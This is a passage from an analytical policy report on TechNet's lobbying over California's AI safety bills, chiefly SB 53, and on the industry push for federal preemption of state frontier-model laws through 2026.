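In its July letter, the coalition objected to calling contractors "employees" because that might confuse their legal status elsewhere. It proposed a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both contractors and employees. Wiener's September text left contractors out, which went further than the coalition had asked in the letter. Someone else may have wanted contractors excluded, or the coalition may have asked for more in private.

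The removal of the audit requirement is the hardest change to connect to TechNet. The July letter came too early to mention audits, and Boykin did not raise them at the hearings. The clearest written objection came from the Consumer Technology Association, which told Newsom on 12 August that the requirement would create an "unworkable compliance regime" and drive innovation out of California (CTA 2025). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, says it also wrote against the bill that month. TechNet may well have lobbied against audits too, but nothing on the public record connects it to their removal.

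TechNet therefore had access to Wiener, and the coalition got several things it had asked for, though no single change can be credited to TechNet alone. Despite the changes, KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* still listed TechNet among the bill's opponents when Newsom signed it.

### Whether the bill can still verify anything

Critics argued that lobbying had removed verification from the bill and left the state to trust developers. Committee staff had argued for audits in July, writing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. They acknowledged that few qualified AI auditors existed, so the requirement would not have taken effect until 2030. By September the bill had no outside check on whether a developer followed its framework. A developer could also redact trade secrets and security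 details from its published documents. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the redacted material, but San Francisco Public Press reported that the state had no such authority under SB 53.

The change on stolen weights may matter more than dropping the audits, because it took effect four years before the audits would have. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilization, said a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag". Under the final text, a developer does not have to report a theft until somebody has died or been injured, when a warning is much less useful.

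The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It required audits, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, covered some incidents that had not yet caused harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is for failing to publish, report or keep a commitment, and it does not put a price on deaths. San Francisco Public Press was less careful than other critics when it divided the maximum by 50 casualties and arrived at $20,000 per life. The fine is still small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the five companies that the newspaper counted. A fine that size would deter them mainly through bad publicity.

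The bill kept some ways of catching a dishonest developer. Employees can report it, the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. These measures depend heavily on insiders, and the whistleblower provisions do not protect outside testers, who might notice a problem first.

Anthropic defended the narrowed bill, writing to legislators that SB 53 applied "trust but verify" through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It said that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks, but competition might tempt them to cut back unless the law held everyone to the same standard. This is a good argument for a modest law, because companies can most easily abandon voluntary promises when a rival is catching up. KQED reported that Meta called the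 law "a positive step" when Newsom signed it.

Anthropic's support does not show that dropping the audits was necessary. The company was not on the list of supporters in July but was on it by September. However, it had also judged SB 1047, which required yearly audits from 2026, to be good on balance. Anthropic had also helped draft SB 53, so it was not an independent judge of the result.

The sponsors' continued support is better evidence that the narrowed bill was still worth passing. Encode, a youth-led co-sponsor, backed the stronger July version in a letter to the Appropriations Committee (Encode, 2025). On 24 September, Encode and its allies wrote to Newsom in support of the narrower version, which they still described as putting the working group's principles into practice (Encode, 2025). Woodside called the transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", meaning that they would help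 legislators decide what to regulate later.

The coalition's complaint about downstream developers also looks weaker against the final text. It wanted an express rule that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability". Such a rule would still have helped, since a developer must report incidents involving its models and might not know whether a heavily modified copy counts as one of them.

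### The law since January 2026

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders cannot count the reports themselves because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

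Published frameworks will be easier to find, but they are weak evidence of the law's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar documents before it passed. A better test is whether any of these companies weakens its commitments, and whether the Attorney General acts when a company breaks them.

The 2025 debate produced predictions about cost and relocation but no measurements. The Consumer Technology Association warned that companies would leave because of the audits, which never became law. The official estimates covered only the state's own spending. Before Wiener moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, the California Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants.

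## The case for federal rules and TechNet's stance on other California AI bills

TechNet's broadest objection to SB 1047 and SB 53 was that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. TechNet has repeated this since 2024, and Congress has still not passed a law on the subject.

### The argument in 2024

In a March 2024 letter that CCIA published, a coalition including TechNet argued that dangerous models could come from places California cannot regulate, so hampering the state's own companies would leave Californians with weaker defences. President Biden's 2023 executive order already required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was helping to write testing guidelines. The coalition argued that a state law with its own definitions would add burdens "without commensurate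 gains in safety" and encourage developers to leave.

The argument about borders is weaker than the coalition wanted, because Congress cannot easily control what a laboratory in China builds either. California also has unusual influence over the AI industry for a state. Its legislators count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*.

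The better argument for federal rules is that the federal government has more of the relevant expertise. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may take classified knowledge, which a new state office would probably lack. This was a reason to oppose the March 2024 text of SB 1047, which would have created a state body to develop safety tests. It is a weaker objection to SB 53, because developers assess their own models under that law and the state mostly receives reports.

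Events soon weakened the claim that Washington was dealing with the problem. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ten months after the coalition had cited it. The coalition had also wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and TechNet was still asking Congress to write the center into law in its *2026 Federal Policy Agenda* (2026).

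### What TechNet wants from Congress

TechNet (2025) set out its federal position most fully in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. It argued that existing laws on product safety, consumer protection and civil rights could manage most AI risks. It asked for common national standards for testing AI and a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until a federal regulatory framework and national standards are adopted".

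That moratorium would have no end date, so the states would stay barred if Congress never agreed on a framework. Companies content with that result would have little reason to help Congress agree.

TechNet has mainly proposed preemption, with few details about what federal law should require. Its 2026 agenda calls for "clear federal safety standards" alongside the preemption of conflicting state laws. TechNet president Linda Moore said in a March 2026 statement that NIST should develop science-based standards, but companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance. TechNet's October letter praised NIST's voluntary risk management framework and suggested that regulators treat companies that follow it as meeting key legal obligations. TechNet's summary of its 2026 policy principles warned against "one-size-fits-all" mandates. Neither the October letter nor the 2026 agenda specifies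 what a frontier developer must do before releasing a model, who would check, or what the penalty would be.

OpenAI, which TechNet has announced as a member, has been more specific. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress adopt the contents of recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. The plan would give companies a single set of rules while keeping the duties California had already imposed.

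TechNet's October letter is also inconsistent about computing power. In a passage on export controls, TechNet criticized definitions of frontier models based on size or training compute, much as its coalitions had done in California. It then recommended that officials focus on compute capacity, among other factors, and called for international standards on "compute risk thresholds". This may just be careless drafting, but it makes the objection to California's compute threshold seem less principled.

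### How much of a patchwork exists

TechNet's case for federal rules relies heavily on counts of state bills. According to its 2026 agenda, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and over 1,700 in 2026 by March. These totals cover every kind of AI bill, and most bills never become law. TechNet also claims in the agenda that the number of enacted laws, which matters more to companies, is rising dramatically. CCIA (2026) likewise reported that state AI regulation expanded this year.

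TechNet's examples don't support the moratorium it requested. In the October letter, it complained that states define "automated decision systems" and "high-risk AI" differently, and that some state rules on privacy and bias audits go beyond federal ones. Those differences could be expensive for a company selling one product nationally. But none of the examples is a law on frontier models, the only kind of law TechNet named in its proposed moratorium.

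The frontier laws are much more alike. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, a 2026 Fortune commentary, dismissed the worry about a patchwork of state laws, saying it "bears little resemblance to reality" because the states that have acted are increasingly setting de facto national standards. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also work together. According to Senator Scott Wiener, he, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly called on frontier developers in September 2026 to agree on a framework for pacing their work.

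Similar laws can still differ, as California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents did in 2025. A company could obey both by meeting the shorter deadline, though it would have two sets of paperwork.

TechNet's *Get the Facts*, a list of answers to critics of preemption, also argues that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most because they cannot afford to comply with dozens of rules. This is a fair point about laws that cover every business using AI, but a weak one about SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties.

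### The failed moratorium of 2025

The House version of the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing their AI regulations for ten years. Thirty-five California legislators from both parties, including Wiener, wrote to congressional leaders to object, calling the ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional". They conceded that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk systems, but they did not want Congress to stop the states from acting before it had acted itself.

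The constitutional objection rested on *Murphy v. NCAA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. The objection would be much weaker against a federal law that set rules for AI companies, so TechNet has a legal reason, as well as a political one, to say what those rules should be.

TechNet described the measure as a pause on "AI model development laws" and said states could still enforce laws on child safety, privacy and discrimination. The House text exempted laws that apply to AI and other technology alike. But its pause also covered laws on AI systems and automated decisions, so TechNet's description was too narrow.

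TechNet's *Get the Facts*, an earlier list of answers from June 2025, also cited a poll that TechNet ran with Morning Consult, in which 76% of voters favoured a single national standard for AI development. TechNet presented this as proof that Americans wanted the pause. However, the pause would have blocked state laws when no national standard existed, and a voter could easily want a national standard without wanting the pause.

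In a TechNet statement, Moore applauded a late compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, but the deal collapsed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### The executive order and the bills in Congress

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order in favour of a national framework. The order told White House officials to draft legislative recommendations that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In a TechNet statement, Moore called it "an important step" and said that Congress needed to act too. She was right about Congress, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks later. In *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025), State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park,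 called Trump's attacks on state regulation reckless and said both parties had already rejected the idea.

In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described preempting state regulation as part of the White House framework's underlying goal. Moore thanked the administration for its leadership. If Congress followed the White House's advice, it could displace the state laws on frontier models without making any new agency responsible for those models.

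Members of Congress have since proposed different approaches. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Moore said it should help advance "the long-overdue conversation" about national rules, according to TechNet. In July, two other representatives introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechNet's coalition had opposed a similar requirement in SB 1047.

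By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Trahan's revised bill sets no binding safety standards. The proposals are not law and would not override stronger state laws.

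The pending federal bills are close to the reverse of what TechNet has asked for. They impose duties and leave stronger state laws in place, whereas TechNet has been specific about preemption and vague about duties. If one of them passed, a developer in California might have to satisfy a federal regulator as well as the state. TechNet assumes that federal rules would replace state ones, which currently looks unlikely.

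### Whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

Newsom never accepted that California had to wait for Congress. In his message vetoing SB 1047, he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. Congress did not, and he has since moved towards stricter state rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom told agencies in September 2026 to develop new AI safety plans, reviving the shutdown idea from SB 1047.

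The Newsom administration's recommendations followed in November and include independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers for the state and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced a bill that would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for this kind of self-improvement, as described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If it passes, California's rules will differ from other states' rules much more than they do under SB 53, which will strengthen TechNet's complaint about a patchwork.

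Wiener told a Washington conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, Broadband Breakfast reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers it too weak for that. The disagreement matters most if federal law bars states from adding stricter rules. A federal version of SB 53 would then fix the rules at what Wiener could get passed in California in 2025, after the audit requirement had been removed. If states could go further, it would extend some duties to the whole country and California could still add audits later. TechNet wants conflicting state laws preempted, so supporters of stronger rules have good reason to ask what the federal standard would contain before they agree.

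### AB 1064 and children's chatbots

Boykin's clearest written statement on a California AI bill concerns AB 1064, which Bauer-Kahan wrote and Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill dealt with companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. It would have barred companies from offering children any that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations.

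TechNet launched an advertising campaign against the bill in September 2025. After the veto, Boykin said in a TechNet statement that the association shared the bill's goal. He warned that the bill threatened students' learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments", crisis response and safety mechanisms. He did not explain how a rule about children's companion chatbots would affect medical treatments.

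His argument about learning tools was stronger. Users can lead a language model to say many things its developer did not intend, so a cautious company might withdraw a product from everyone under 18 to avoid breaking the law. Newsom gave much the same reason for the veto, writing that the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on pressure from the technology industry. Bauer-Kahan and her colleagues had already listed chatbots' "inappropriate relationships with children" among the harms that states must be free to address. By the bill's logic, a company that could not rule out such conversations should not offer the chatbot to children. Supporters would therefore have expected companies to withdraw some chatbots, and the dispute was over how many useful products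 would disappear along with the dangerous ones.

In June 2025, TechNet said that states would still be able to protect children online during a federal pause. Three months later it was campaigning against AB 1064, California's attempt to do so. TechNet can consistently defend a state's power to pass a bill and oppose the bill itself, but people worried about children's safety had reason to take less comfort in its assurances about preemption.

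### AB 1018 and automated decisions

TechNet also campaigned against another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, AB 1018, which covered automated systems that make or help make important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs. Bauer-Kahan drew the bill's principles from the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, according to CalMatters (2025). California, unlike Colorado, had not passed a law requiring disclosure of such decisions.

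TechNet announced its advertising campaign on 18 August 2025, warning of the "risks" of AB 1018, and posted two video advertisements on its page *The Impact of CA AB 1018*. The bill stalled in September. The advertisements may have contributed, but their timing alone doesn't prove it.

The October letter to the White House does not discuss AB 1018, but it gives a better idea of TechNet's thinking on automated decisions. TechNet complained about conflicting state definitions and argued that rules requiring human oversight can suppress innovation. It preferred rules based on measured results, such as an automated vehicle's safety record. That approach works well when officials can count collisions. But someone wrongly rejected for a job by an automated system also needs to know that the system was involved, and an average error rate would not show that.

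### Objections that recur

TechNet and its coalitions often start by agreeing with a bill's goal, then argue that the bill would fail to achieve it and would deprive people of useful technology. The 2024 coalition warned of losing AI tools that might protect Californians from dangerous models, and Boykin warned of losing learning tools. TechNet and its coalitions also often object to conflicting definitions, as in the letters on SB 1047 and TechNet's federal comments on automated decisions.

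The objections to compute thresholds, safety decisions before training and responsibility for openly released weights are specific to frontier models. So is the worry about giving the state confidential reports on models developers use internally.

One recurring objection does not apply well to AB 1064 and AB 1018. The coalition faulted SB 1047 for regulating AI technology instead of its high-risk applications, and Moore still asks Congress to focus on high-risk uses. But Bauer-Kahan's two bills targeted particular uses, and TechNet opposed both. In its October letter, TechNet said that states should have room to address "high-risk consumer-facing applications" where existing law leaves a gap, which arguably describes companion chatbots for children. TechNet may have had good reasons to dislike how both bills were drafted, but its preference for regulating uses would be more convincing if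 it named a strict rule on uses that it would accept.
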